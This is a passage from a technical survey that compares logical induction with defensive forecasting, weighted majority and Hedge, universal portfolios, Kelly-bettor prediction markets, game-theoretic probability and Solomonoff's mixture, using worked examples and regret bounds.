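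Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing. If Skeptic neither buys nor sells at some price, Forecaster chooses that price. Otherwise, because Skeptic's trade varies continuously with the price, Skeptic either buys at every price or sells at every price. Forecaster sets the price to 1 if Skeptic buys and to 0 if Skeptic sells. This is the single-sentence case of MarketMaker, without the rounding. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, calls this result "mathematically trivial" and extends it to forecasts with many components. The extension needs a fixed-point theorem, as MarketMaker does when it prices many sentences.

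The method turns a test of forecasts into a way of making them. If a betting strategy gets rich whenever forecasts have some fault, then forecasts chosen to keep the strategy from getting rich will not have that fault, whatever the outcomes are. But the forecasts are only as good as the test. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with a test that checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The resulting method forecasts 0 in the first round and then repeats the previous outcome. If the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 1, so every forecast is wrong even though both averages are 1/2.

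Vovk and colleagues get more useful forecasts by adding up many betting strategies. Each one checks a narrow range of probabilities, for example whether events with forecasts near 30% happen about 30% of the time. They tested a simplified version of this method on 1,000 random bits, finding each forecast by halving the search interval ten times. The forecasts nearly matched those from Laplace's rule, which closely follows the share of ones seen so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. A logical inductor greatly extends this approach by adding up every efficient trader.

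Both methods also give the same answer to a well-known paradox. Philip Dawid imagined an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, so any forecast below 50% is too low and any other forecast is too high. Vovk and colleagues show that defensive forecasts approach 50%, where continuous betting strategies cannot sharply separate the two cases. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly prove that a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents for sentences of the form "my price on day $n$ is below 50 cents".

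Forecaster can also handle strategies that jump if it may choose its forecasts at random. Suppose a trader buys one share at 50 cents or less and sells one at any higher price. At any fixed price, it gains at least 50 cents in one of the two outcomes. But if a fair coin decides whether the price is 50 or 50.1 cents, the trader's average gain is only 0.05 cents in either outcome, as long as the outcome does not depend on the coin. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the random version follows from the continuous one, by smearing the strategy to make it continuous. MarketMaker does not choose its prices at random, so it needs strategies that are already continuous.

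Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, traces the idea back to Leonid Levin. In 1976 Levin proved that for any statistical test of a certain broad kind, some probability forecast passes whatever happens. Levin's ideal forecast is uncomputable and passes a universal test that covers all the computable ones. A logical inductor is computable, but it only has to avoid being exploited by efficient traders.

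Defensive forecasting does not need plausible worlds because Reality settles every ticket before the next round, whereas a share in logical induction may never be settled.

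## Weighted majority and Hedge

The supertrader gives each trader a fixed weight. Most methods for combining forecasters instead lower a forecaster's weight when it does badly. These methods come from online learning, the study of programs that learn the outcome of each prediction before making the next one. Researchers in this field call any source of predictions an expert.

### Halving the weight of experts that err

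*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) combines experts that answer yes-or-no questions. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. When the correct answer arrives, it multiplies each wrong expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1, which we set to 1/2.

In the run below, expert A always says yes, B always says no, and C alternates, starting with yes.

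| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Prediction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | no | no |
| 3 | 1/4, 1, 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | no | no |
| 5 | 1/8, 1/2, 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/2 | yes | no |
| 6 | 1/16, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/4 | no | no |

The algorithm makes three mistakes, and B, the best expert, makes one. From round 6 on, B has more weight than the other two experts combined, so the algorithm copies B at least until B errs again.

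The number of mistakes has a limit because each one costs the experts a lot of weight. When the algorithm errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That half shrinks by a factor of two, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. With $N$ experts and $m$ mistakes by the algorithm, the final total is at most $N(3/4)^m$. An expert that made $m_i$ mistakes still has a weight of $2^{-m_i}$, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Therefore

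$$2^{-m_i} \le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{m_i + \log_2 N}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m_i + \log_2 N).$$

For the run above, this allows up to six mistakes.

Replacing the factor 1/2 with one closer to 1 brings the 2.41 in front of $m_i$ down towards 2, but increases the part of the bound that depends on $N$. No deterministic algorithm that answers yes or no can guarantee a coefficient below 2. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and the correct answer is always the opposite of the algorithm's. The algorithm is then wrong every time, while one of the two experts is wrong at most half the time.

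Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version that avoids this by picking an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This version's long-run rate of mistakes can come as close as we like to the best expert's. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives an optimal randomised rule, whose expected number of mistakes is about half the earlier bound for rules without randomness.

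### Hedge

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) opens with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets some friends bet for him. He stakes the same sum on every race and divides it among them according to how well they have done. The paper's algorithm, Hedge, divides weight among experts in the same way, and works for any experts whose loss in each round lies between 0 and 1.

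Expert $i$ starts with a positive weight $w_i$, and the starting weights add up to 1. Freund and Schapire call them a "prior", because they can favour the experts that seem most likely to do well. Once expert $i$ has lost $L_i$ in total, its share of the next stake is proportional to

$$w_i\,e^{-\eta L_i}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how quickly losses reduce an expert's share. Hedge's loss in a round is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by their shares.

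The regret to an expert is how much more Hedge loses in total than that expert does. After $T$ rounds it satisfies

$$L_{\text{Hedge}} - L_i \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/w_i)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,T}{8}.$$

The proof again follows the total weight, $Z_t$, which starts at $Z_0 = 1$. If the experts have shares $p_i$ and losses $\ell_i$ in round $t$, then

$$\ln\frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}} = \ln \sum_i p_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i}.$$

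Treat the right-hand side as a function of $\eta$. It is zero at $\eta = 0$, where its slope is minus Hedge's loss in that round. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, which can never exceed 1/4. The function is therefore at most $-\eta$ times Hedge's loss plus $\eta^2/8$. Adding up all the rounds gives

$$\ln Z_T \le -\eta L_{\text{Hedge}} + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

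But the total is at least expert $i$'s own weight, so $\ln Z_T \ge -\ln(1/w_i) - \eta L_i$. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound.

The best learning rate for expert $i$ is $\sqrt{8\ln(1/w_i)/T}$, which gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/w_i)}$. For an expert with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million) over 10,000 rounds, $\ln(1/w_i)$ is about 13.9, so the best learning rate is about 0.105 and the regret is at most about 263, or less than 0.03 per round.

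Freund and Schapire's bound depends on the expert's loss instead of the number of rounds. If we know in advance that the expert will lose at most 100 in total, their learning rate limits the regret to about 67.

Usually nobody knows in advance which expert will do best, so nobody knows which learning rate to use. With the rate that suits a prior weight of 1/2, the bound for the expert with weight $2^{-20}$ rises from 263 to 618. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) presents AdaNormalHedge, which accepts a prior but needs no learning rate. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related method that competes with every top fraction of $N$ experts at once, such as the best 1% or the best 10%. The bound depends on how much the experts' results vary instead of on the number of rounds, but it includes a term that grows with $\log N$, so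 it does not directly cover an infinite list.

### Infinitely many experts

The proof for Hedge works unchanged for an infinite list of experts, because it needs only positive prior weights that add up to 1. But a computer can't update infinitely many weights, so Littlestone and Warmuth's version of weighted majority starts with only the first few experts and adds more as it makes mistakes. The starting weights determine both how many mistakes it can make and how many experts it has to run.

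| Starting weight of expert $i$ | Most mistakes if expert 1,000 is always right | Experts in use after 50 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(i(i+1))$ | 50 | about 3.1 billion |
| $2^{-i}$ | 2,411 | 32 |

If the weights shrink slowly along the list of experts, the algorithm makes few mistakes before it finds an expert far down the list, but it must run a huge number of experts. Halving the weight at each step keeps the pool small but leads to many more mistakes.

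Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, prove that a computable learner can compete with every expert on any list that a program can write out, provided each expert always gives an answer. Their learner works in blocks of 2, 4, 8, … rounds and starts block $k$ afresh, with equal weights on the first $k$ experts. The standard bound for equal weights limits the regret in block $k$ to $\sqrt{2^{k-1}\ln k}$, so the regret per round relative to any given expert tends to zero. (The paper's appendix swaps the numbers of rounds and experts in this bound and gets a much smaller total, but correcting this does not change the conclusion.) Expert 20 joins only after more than a million rounds, whereas a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ would have included it from the start.

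Kalociński and Steifer also prove a converse. If a computable learner's average regret tends to zero for every function in some class of yes-or-no functions, whatever the answers are, then a program can list computable functions that include the whole class. For a deterministic learner that gives an answer after any finite record of past rounds, a program can list all the records, and each record fixes the learner's answer to every possible next question. Each function in the class matches all of the learner's answers after some record, since otherwise one could keep choosing questions that the learner gets wrong. So a computable learner of this kind implicitly contains a list of experts.

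An infinite list may also contain many good experts. Freund and Schapire show that the regret to the worst member of any group depends on the group's total prior weight, so extra copies of a good expert help. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) uses group weights for questions with any number of possible answers. For a class with complexity dimension $d$, it constructs a prior under which the experts that fall short of a given hypothesis by at most $s$ have total weight at least $(s/(2eT))^d$. The number of possible answers does not appear in this formula.

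*Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) replaces the list of experts with an interval in which every point is an expert, and assumes that losses change only gradually from one point to the next. This assumption doesn't hold for traders, because changing one instruction in a trader's program can reverse all its trades.

### Losses without a limit

Hedge's bound requires a limit on each round's losses. If an expert can lose up to 100 in a round instead of 1, the bound becomes 100 times as large, and without a limit there is no bound. Traders' losses have no such limit, and Trader B from the earlier example loses $2^n$ dollars on day $n$.

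Some newer methods adjust to the size of the losses as they go. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a bound for one of them, AdaHedge, with a prior and losses of any size. If $r_t$ is the gap between the largest and smallest loss in round $t$, the regret to expert $i$ is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt5}{2}\left(1+\ln\frac1{w_i}\right)\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \cdots + r_T^2}.$$

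If Trader B and Trader A, who gains 1 dollar a day, each have a prior weight of 1/2, then after 20 days the bound allows a regret of about 2.3 million dollars, although A has gained only 20 dollars. In practice the method would soon give B almost no weight. But another trader could make small profits until it had most of the weight and then lose far more than all the traders had gained.

Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, allow losses of any size as long as huge ones are rare. They assume that, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the average of $|\text{loss}|^{1+\epsilon}$ is at most $\theta$ for every expert in every round, given what has happened so far. The best possible regret against $K$ experts then grows like

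$$(\theta T)^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}}\,(\log K)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}},$$

and their algorithm achieves this without knowing $\epsilon$ or $\theta$. When $\epsilon = 1$, the regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, as for Hedge. When $\epsilon = 1/2$, it grows with $T^{2/3}$. The assumption suits stock returns, one of their examples, but not a trader whose program doubles its losses every day.

Running Hedge on budgeted traders would not solve the problem, because a budget limits only a trader's total loss. A trader with a budget of 1 dollar that has won 1,000,000 dollars can still lose 1,000,001 dollars in a day.

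### Answers that arrive late or never

Hedge updates its weights after every round, so it needs to know each expert's loss by then. But in logical induction, a bet may take years to settle or may never settle.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows how badly long delays can mislead a learner. In its example, forecasters predict a series of fair coin flips. They predict the first flip once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they see the result of each flip only after making all their predictions for it. The best forecast is always 50%. A forecaster's loss is the square of its error, so a cautious forecaster who always says 50% loses 1/4 per prediction. A gambler who always says "certainly heads" loses 0 per prediction if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails.

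Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads. After 1,111 predictions, the gambler has lost 111 and the cautious forecaster about 278. With a learning rate of 0.1, Hedge would multiply the ratio of the gambler's weight to the cautious forecaster's by about 17 million. It would then follow the gambler for the next 10,000 predictions, which are all about a single fair coin.

If the list also contains a gambler who always bets on tails, no learner's average regret can tend to zero. Whichever side of a coin the learner favors, the coin will land on the other side about half the time, and the latest coin accounts for nine tenths of all predictions so far. Giving later predictions less weight would help with these coins, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor point out that the problem returns if the delays grow faster.

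The EvOp algorithm compares forecasters in pairs. It uses only predictions on which the two clearly disagree, and waits to learn the answer to each before using another. A gambler is therefore tested once per coin instead of thousands of times. EvOp follows the forecaster whose worst comparison with any rival is the least bad, after penalizing forecasters further down the list.

EvOp can use an infinite list of forecasters, and they may abstain. If one of them makes the best possible predictions on some series of questions, and all the answers eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on that series converge to that forecaster's. But convergence may take an extremely long time. In the coin example, more than a million predictions provide at most seven tests. If no forecaster on the list is optimal, EvOp is also not guaranteed to follow the best one.

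A logical inductor handles delay differently, because Budgeter values every unsettled bet at its worst plausible outcome and so can limit a gambler before any answer arrives. If the coins were sentences priced at 50 cents and the gambler bought one share per prediction, a copy of the gambler with a budget of 10 dollars and no earlier winnings could buy at most 20 shares before any coin landed.

### Experts that abstain and traders that correct prices

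Hedge scores every expert in every round, but most traders deal in only a few sentences. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) studies experts that may abstain, called specialists. One of its examples is sorting texts into categories, where an expert may abstain on most texts.

We can adapt Hedge to specialists, which are experts that may abstain, by averaging only over the experts that predict and assigning each abstaining expert the same loss as Hedge. Suppose two experts with shares of 30% and 10% predict and lose 0 and 1, while a third with 60% abstains. Hedge loses 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and so does the third expert. Including the third expert doesn't change the average, so the earlier proof still works. The rounds where a specialist abstains add nothing to Hedge's regret against it, so the bound compares the two only on the questions that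 specialist answers.

This solves the problem of abstaining, but it can make the combined forecasts inconsistent. If one specialist gives φ a probability of 70%, another gives "not φ" 60%, and nobody else forecasts either, the combined probabilities add up to 130%.

In a market, a trader with no forecast for φ could sell one share of each sentence at these prices, receiving 1.30 dollars and owing exactly 1 dollar. An ordinary expert can't respond in this way because it gives its advice without knowing the combined forecast. EvOp has the same weakness, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor see no reason to expect its probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1.

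### How the guarantees differ

Hedge earns nearly as much as its best expert, while the supertrader only has to make unlimited profits when one of its members does. Suppose trader 20 gains 1 dollar a day for 10,000 days, and its copies have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$ in the supertrader. Those copies earn the supertrader about one cent in total. If every trader gained between 0 and 1 dollar a day, Hedge with the same prior could earn at least 9,737 dollars. This is because the bound on Hedge's shortfall depends on the logarithm of the trader's weight, whereas the supertrader multiplies the trader's profit by the weight itself.

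However, Hedge's total regret can grow without limit, even though it is small per round. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T\log M}$ against $M$ experts over $T$ rounds. A trader with limited losses would exploit a market if its total profits grew like $\sqrt{T}$.

A logical inductor must keep such a trader's total profit below a fixed limit forever, but the limit can be very high. For the copy of trader 20 with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is about 6.3 million dollars. If we count one unit of regret as one dollar, Hedge's regret bound for a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ reaches that limit only after 5.7 trillion rounds.

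## Universal portfolios and markets of bettors

Hedge uses a formula to move weight from bad experts to good ones. An investor can get a similar effect by dividing money among several strategies and letting each one reinvest its own earnings. A strategy's weight is then the money it holds, so strategies that do well gain influence automatically.

### Constant rebalanced portfolios

A constant rebalanced portfolio resets each asset to a fixed fraction of total wealth at the start of every day. Suppose an investor splits 1 dollar equally between cash and a stock that doubles on the first day and halves on the second. After the first day, the investor has 50 cents in cash and 1 dollar in stock. Rebalancing puts 75 cents in each. The stock then halves, which leaves 75 + 37.5 = 112.5 cents. The investor is 12.5% ahead, although the stock is back at its original price.

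If the fraction in stock is $b$, wealth over the two days grows by a factor of

$$(1+b)\left(1-\tfrac b2\right) = 1 + \tfrac12\,b(1-b).$$

This is largest at $b = 1/2$. It equals 1 for an investor who holds only cash or only stock.

Cover and Ordentlich, in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, give a reason to compare other strategies with constant rebalanced portfolios. If each day's price changes are independent draws from the same distribution, one of these portfolios has the best possible long-run growth. But an investor would have to know the distribution to identify it.

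### Splitting the money among all of them

The universal portfolio, which dates from 1991, doesn't need this knowledge. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) describes it as giving equal sums to managers, one for each possible $b$, and pooling the wealth at the end. Money never moves between managers. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) compares this to buying and holding strategies instead of stocks.

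The managers exist only on paper. If $S_n(b)$ is what 1 dollar becomes after $n$ days with a fraction $b$ in stock, the real investor's fraction for the next day is the average of all the managers' fractions, weighted by their wealth:

$$\hat b_{n+1} = \frac{\int_0^1 b\,S_n(b)\,db}{\int_0^1 S_n(b)\,db}.$$

In the example, the investor starts with half in stock and has 1.50 dollars after the first day. Managers with more stock have now earned more, so the fraction rises to 5/9. The stock then halves, which multiplies the investor's wealth by 13/18 and leaves 13/12 dollars, a gain of about 8.3%. Averaging the managers' results directly gives the same answer:

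$$\int_0^1 \left(1+\tfrac12\,b(1-b)\right)db = 1+\tfrac1{12}.$$

The table continues the pattern of doubling and halving.

| Days | Stock alone (dollars) | Best constant portfolio (dollars) | Universal portfolio (dollars) | Universal as a fraction of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.083 | 96% |
| 20 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.34 | 72% |
| 200 | 1 | about 130,400 | about 34,500 | 26% |

The fraction in the last column falls, but the growth rates stay close. Over 200 days the best portfolio gains about 6.1% a day and the universal one about 5.4%.

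Real stocks rarely swing like this. Cover tested the method on 22 years of New York Stock Exchange prices, using two stocks chosen for their volatility, which rose by factors of 8.9 and 4.1. The best constant portfolio grew by a factor of 73.6 and the universal portfolio by 38.7. With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved closely together, the universal portfolio barely beat the two stocks.

These tests ignored trading costs. Blum and Kalai, in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, charged a 2% commission on purchases and sales, rebalanced monthly and no longer found spectacular gains. They also suggest an approximation that takes little computation: divide the money among randomly chosen constant portfolios. In published tests with two stocks, the best portfolio made less than twice as much as the universal one. When this holds, dividing the money among 1,000 random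 portfolios has at least a 90% chance of earning at least 90% as much as the universal portfolio.

### Why a continuum of portfolios costs so little

With two assets, the universal portfolio always has at least $1/(n+1)$ of the best constant portfolio's wealth after $n$ days. Blum and Kalai prove this by showing that portfolios close to the best one do almost as well.

Suppose the best portfolio is half stock and half cash. A portfolio with 45% in stock and 55% in cash invests 90% of its money as the best one does and keeps the other 10% in cash. The value of that 10% can't fall below zero, so each day the portfolio's wealth is multiplied by at least 0.9 times the best portfolio's growth factor. In general, let $a$ be the smallest fraction of a portfolio that we must set aside so that the rest is split in the same proportions as the best one. After $n$ days, the portfolio has at least $(1-a)^n$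 times the best one's wealth.

We also need to know how many portfolios have a small $a$. If $b^*$ is the best fraction, the portfolios that need to set aside at most $t$ are those of the form $(1-t)\,b^* + t\,z$, where $z$ lies between 0 and 1. They fill an interval of length $t$. So if we choose $b$ at random, with all values equally likely, $a$ is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average wealth is therefore at least

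$$\int_0^1 (1-a)^n\,da = \frac1{n+1}$$

of the best portfolio's.

Any single portfolio has zero weight in this average, but the portfolios with $a \le 1/(n+1)$ have a total weight of $1/(n+1)$, and each ends with more than $1/e$, or 37%, of the best one's wealth. The investor is in effect choosing among roughly $n$ distinguishable portfolios instead of uncountably many. After 10,000 days the guaranteed fraction is 1/10,001, but this lowers average daily growth by less than 0.1 percentage points.

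With $m$ assets, the guaranteed fraction is

$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}^{-1} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{(n+1)^{m-1}},$$

since a portfolio now has $m-1$ fractions to choose. The bound is exact for two assets if one always keeps its value and the other becomes worthless every day. The best portfolio then keeps its dollar, and the universal portfolio has $\int_0^1 b^n\,db = 1/(n+1)$ dollars left.

Cover and Ordentlich improve the guarantee to $1/\big(2(n+1)^{(m-1)/2}\big)$ by giving more of the money to portfolios that hold mostly one asset. For two assets, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a bound equivalent to guaranteeing the fraction $1/\sqrt{\pi(n+1)}$. After 200 days this fraction is about 1/25, compared with 1/201 for equal shares. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) uses the same unequal shares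 in statistical tests, where money won by betting against a hypothesis counts as evidence against it.

The same averaging also works when the starting date is unknown. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) mixes universal portfolios that start in different rounds. Suppose there are three assets and the portfolio starting in round $s$ has weight $\pi_s$. Then the mixture's wealth in round $t$ is at least $\pi_s/(2(t-s)+3)$ times what the best constant portfolio could have made since round $s$.

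Some families of strategies are too varied for any method of this kind. Blum and Kalai consider portfolios that may rebalance on some days and skip others. In their example, one of two stocks keeps its value each day while the other loses almost everything, and a coin toss decides which. An investor without foresight loses about half the money each day, on average. An investor who knew the future could rebalance only just before the surviving stock changes, and after 20 days would have, on average, over 2,000 times as much as the one without foresight. There are $2^n$ possible rebalancing schedules for $n$ days, so the weight available for each shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. If a program on a fixed list computes a schedule, that schedule keeps its weight forever, but most schedules have no short program.

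### Bettors who stake a fraction of their wealth

A prediction market can also shift influence between bettors by changing their wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study bettors who follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. A share costs $p$ dollars and pays 1 dollar if some event happens. A bettor who gives the event a probability $q > p$ spends a fraction $(q-p)/(1-p)$ of their wealth on shares. If $q < p$, they spend a fraction $(p-q)/p$ on the opposite bet, which costs $1-p$ dollars a share.

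In both cases, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $q/p$ if the event happens and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it does not. This determines the price. The bettors trade only with one another, so their total wealth cannot change. If bettor $i$ believes $q_i$ and has a fraction $w_i$ of the total, then

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{q_i}{p} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \sum_i w_i\,q_i.$$

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

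Suppose three bettors start with 100 dollars each and never change the probabilities they give an event. The event happens in round 1 but not in round 2.

| Bettor's belief | Wealth at the start (dollars) | After round 1 (dollars) | After round 2 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 84.21 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 131.58 |
| 80% | 100 | 160 | 84.21 |
| Price in the next round | 50 cents | 62 cents | 50 cents |

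In round 1, the first and third bettors each stake 60 dollars against the other, and the second does not bet. The third wins, so the price rises to 62 cents. In round 2, the second bettor thinks the price is too high and joins the first in betting against the event, and both gain.

The bettors' wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of three hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, a different bettor's belief is the true probability, and the three hypotheses start out equally likely. The probability of one event and one non-event is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the first hypothesis, 0.25 under the second and 0.16 under the third. Bayes' rule then gives the hypotheses probabilities of about 28%, 44% and 28%, which are also the bettors' shares of the 300 dollars.

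The market also does nearly as well as its best bettor, whatever happens. Measure a forecaster's loss in each round by the logarithmic loss, $-\ln$ of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the market's total loss is $L$ and bettor $i$'s is $L_i$, multiplying the wealth factors from all rounds shows that the bettor ends with $w_i\,e^{L-L_i}$ of the total wealth. This cannot exceed 1, so

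$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac1{w_i}.$$

The market's regret relative to a bettor who starts with $2^{-20}$ of the wealth never exceeds 13.9. Hedge's bound for the same weight is 263 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hedge works for any losses between 0 and 1, whereas the market's bound depends on the logarithmic loss. A bettor who gives a probability of zero to an event that happens has infinite logarithmic loss and loses all its wealth.

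Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with random fixed beliefs. The market price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened. When the bettors staked only a fifth of what the Kelly rule recommends, the price was more volatile and depended more on recent outcomes. A bettor who stakes this fraction acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average, one fifth their own belief and four fifths the market's.

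A Kelly bettor with a fixed belief $q$ is a constant rebalanced portfolio, because betting this way gives the same results as putting a fraction $q$ of wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no" every round. If wealth starts out spread evenly over all beliefs from 0 to 1, the market as a whole is a universal portfolio. If the event has happened in $k$ of $n$ rounds, the price of "yes" is then $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession.

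Cover and Ordentlich show that betting markets like this, where only one asset pays off each round, are the hardest case for a universal portfolio. They also connect the problem to data compression. A mixture of all possible coin biases gives any sequence of 1,000 tosses at least 1/1,001 of the probability that the best bias gives it. A code based on the mixture therefore needs at most about 10 more bits than one designed for that bias.

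Garrabrant and colleagues cite the work on Kelly bettors as a similar way of reading prices as beliefs, and see logical induction as extending the idea to every sentence of a formal language. But a logical inductor's prices are not a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. Its traders submit orders instead of probabilities, and the orders need not balance, because the market can take the other side.

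### Mixtures of strategies that never go into debt

The idea most similar to the supertrader comes from game-theoretic probability, which derives the laws of chance from betting games. *Probability and Finance* (Shafer and Vovk, 2001) bases the theory on the principle that Skeptic, the bettor in defensive forecasting, will not become infinitely rich without risking bankruptcy. This principle replaces the usual statement that some event has probability zero.

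In this theory, as Vovk defines it, Skeptic can "force" a property if some strategy never lets Skeptic's capital fall below zero and makes it tend to infinity whenever the property fails. To force a complicated property, Skeptic may need several strategies at once. A lemma in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007) combines any sequence of them into a "master" strategy, using positive weights $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ that add up to 1. Skeptic starts with 1 dollar and gives strategy $k$ a stake of $v_k$ dollars. If strategy $k$ would have turned 1 dollar into $K^k_n$ dollars by round $n$, the total is

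$$K_n = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} v_k\,K^k_n \;\ge\; v_k\,K^k_n \quad\text{for each } k.$$

The inequality holds because no strategy's capital is ever negative. If one member's capital tends to infinity, the total does too.

Vovk and colleagues use this kind of mixture to test whether outcomes match their forecasts on average. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if a coin lands heads and always costs 50 cents. One strategy buys $\varepsilon$ tickets for each dollar it has, so heads multiplies its capital by $1+\varepsilon/2$ and tails multiplies it by $1-\varepsilon/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the strategy loses money even on a coin that favors heads. A mixture solves this by including smaller and smaller values of $\varepsilon$.

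The table shows what happens if 5,200 of 10,000 tosses land heads.

| $\varepsilon$ | Starting stake (dollars) | What each dollar becomes (dollars) | Final value of the stake (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 236 | 29 |
| 1/16 | 1/16 | 2,036 | 127 |
| 1/32 | 1/32 | 153 | 5 |
| all smaller values | 1/32 | varies | less than 1 |

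The mixture turns 1 dollar into about 162 dollars, although three quarters of that dollar went to strategies that lost nearly everything. If heads continued to make up 52% of the tosses, the mixture's capital would grow without limit. A similar mixture that sells tickets profits from coins that favor tails.

### How the supertrader differs

The supertrader has the same form if we treat it as an investment fund with 2 dollars of starting money. If the trades of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$ are worth $V^{k,b}_n(W)$ in a plausible world $W$, the copy has $b + V^{k,b}_n(W)$ dollars there before weighting, which is never negative. The fund as a whole has

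$$2 + W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}F_i\Big) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b}\Big(b + V^{k,b}_n(W)\Big).$$

This is a mixture of capital processes that never go below zero.

In the betting games, whoever proves a theorem designs the strategies so that none of them goes into debt. The supertrader has to include every trader on its list, even those that would go into debt, so Budgeter limits how much each one can lose.

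The supertrader's members also don't have to reinvest their profits. A Kelly bettor whose wealth doubles will double its next bet at the same price. But a trader that buys one share a day keeps doing so however much it has won, so its influence on prices doesn't grow. A trader can make larger trades as its profits grow only if its program includes that rule.

Kelly bettors and Skeptic learn each outcome before they bet again, so their wealth is always a single number. Suppose instead that round 1 of the three-bettor example concerns a sentence that arithmetic never settles. The bettor who gave it 20% has 40 dollars in worlds where it is true and 160 dollars in worlds where it is false. The bettor who gave it 80% has the reverse. If their beliefs about a second sentence are again 20%, 50% and 80%, the wealth-weighted price of that sentence is 62 cents in worlds where the first is true and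 38 cents in worlds where it is false. The market can publish only one price, but the formula gives two. A logical inductor avoids this problem because neither Budgeter nor MarketMaker requires a trader's wealth to be a single number.

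## Solomonoff's mixture of all programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence of bits by combining the forecasts of every program that could predict it. As in the market of Kelly bettors, a program gains influence when it assigns a high probability to what happens. But there are infinitely many programs, and each program's starting weight depends on its length.

### The weighted sum

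A predictor gives a probability to each possible next bit. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually came gives its probability for the whole sequence $x$, written $\mu_i(x)$. If the program for predictor $i$ is $\ell_i$ bits long, the mixture's probability for $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\mu_i(x).$$

Because no program's code is the beginning of another's, the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1.

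Suppose there are only three programs. Program A has the code 0 and treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Program B has the code 10 and assigns probability 1 to every bit being 1. Program C has the code 11 and assigns probability 1 to the bits alternating, starting with 1. The actual sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0. Each program's column shows its weight multiplied by its probability for the bits so far.

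| Bits so far | A | B | C | Total | Mixture's probability for the bit that comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/6 |
| 101 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 9/10 |
| 1010 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/4 | 9/32 | 17/18, if it is 1 |

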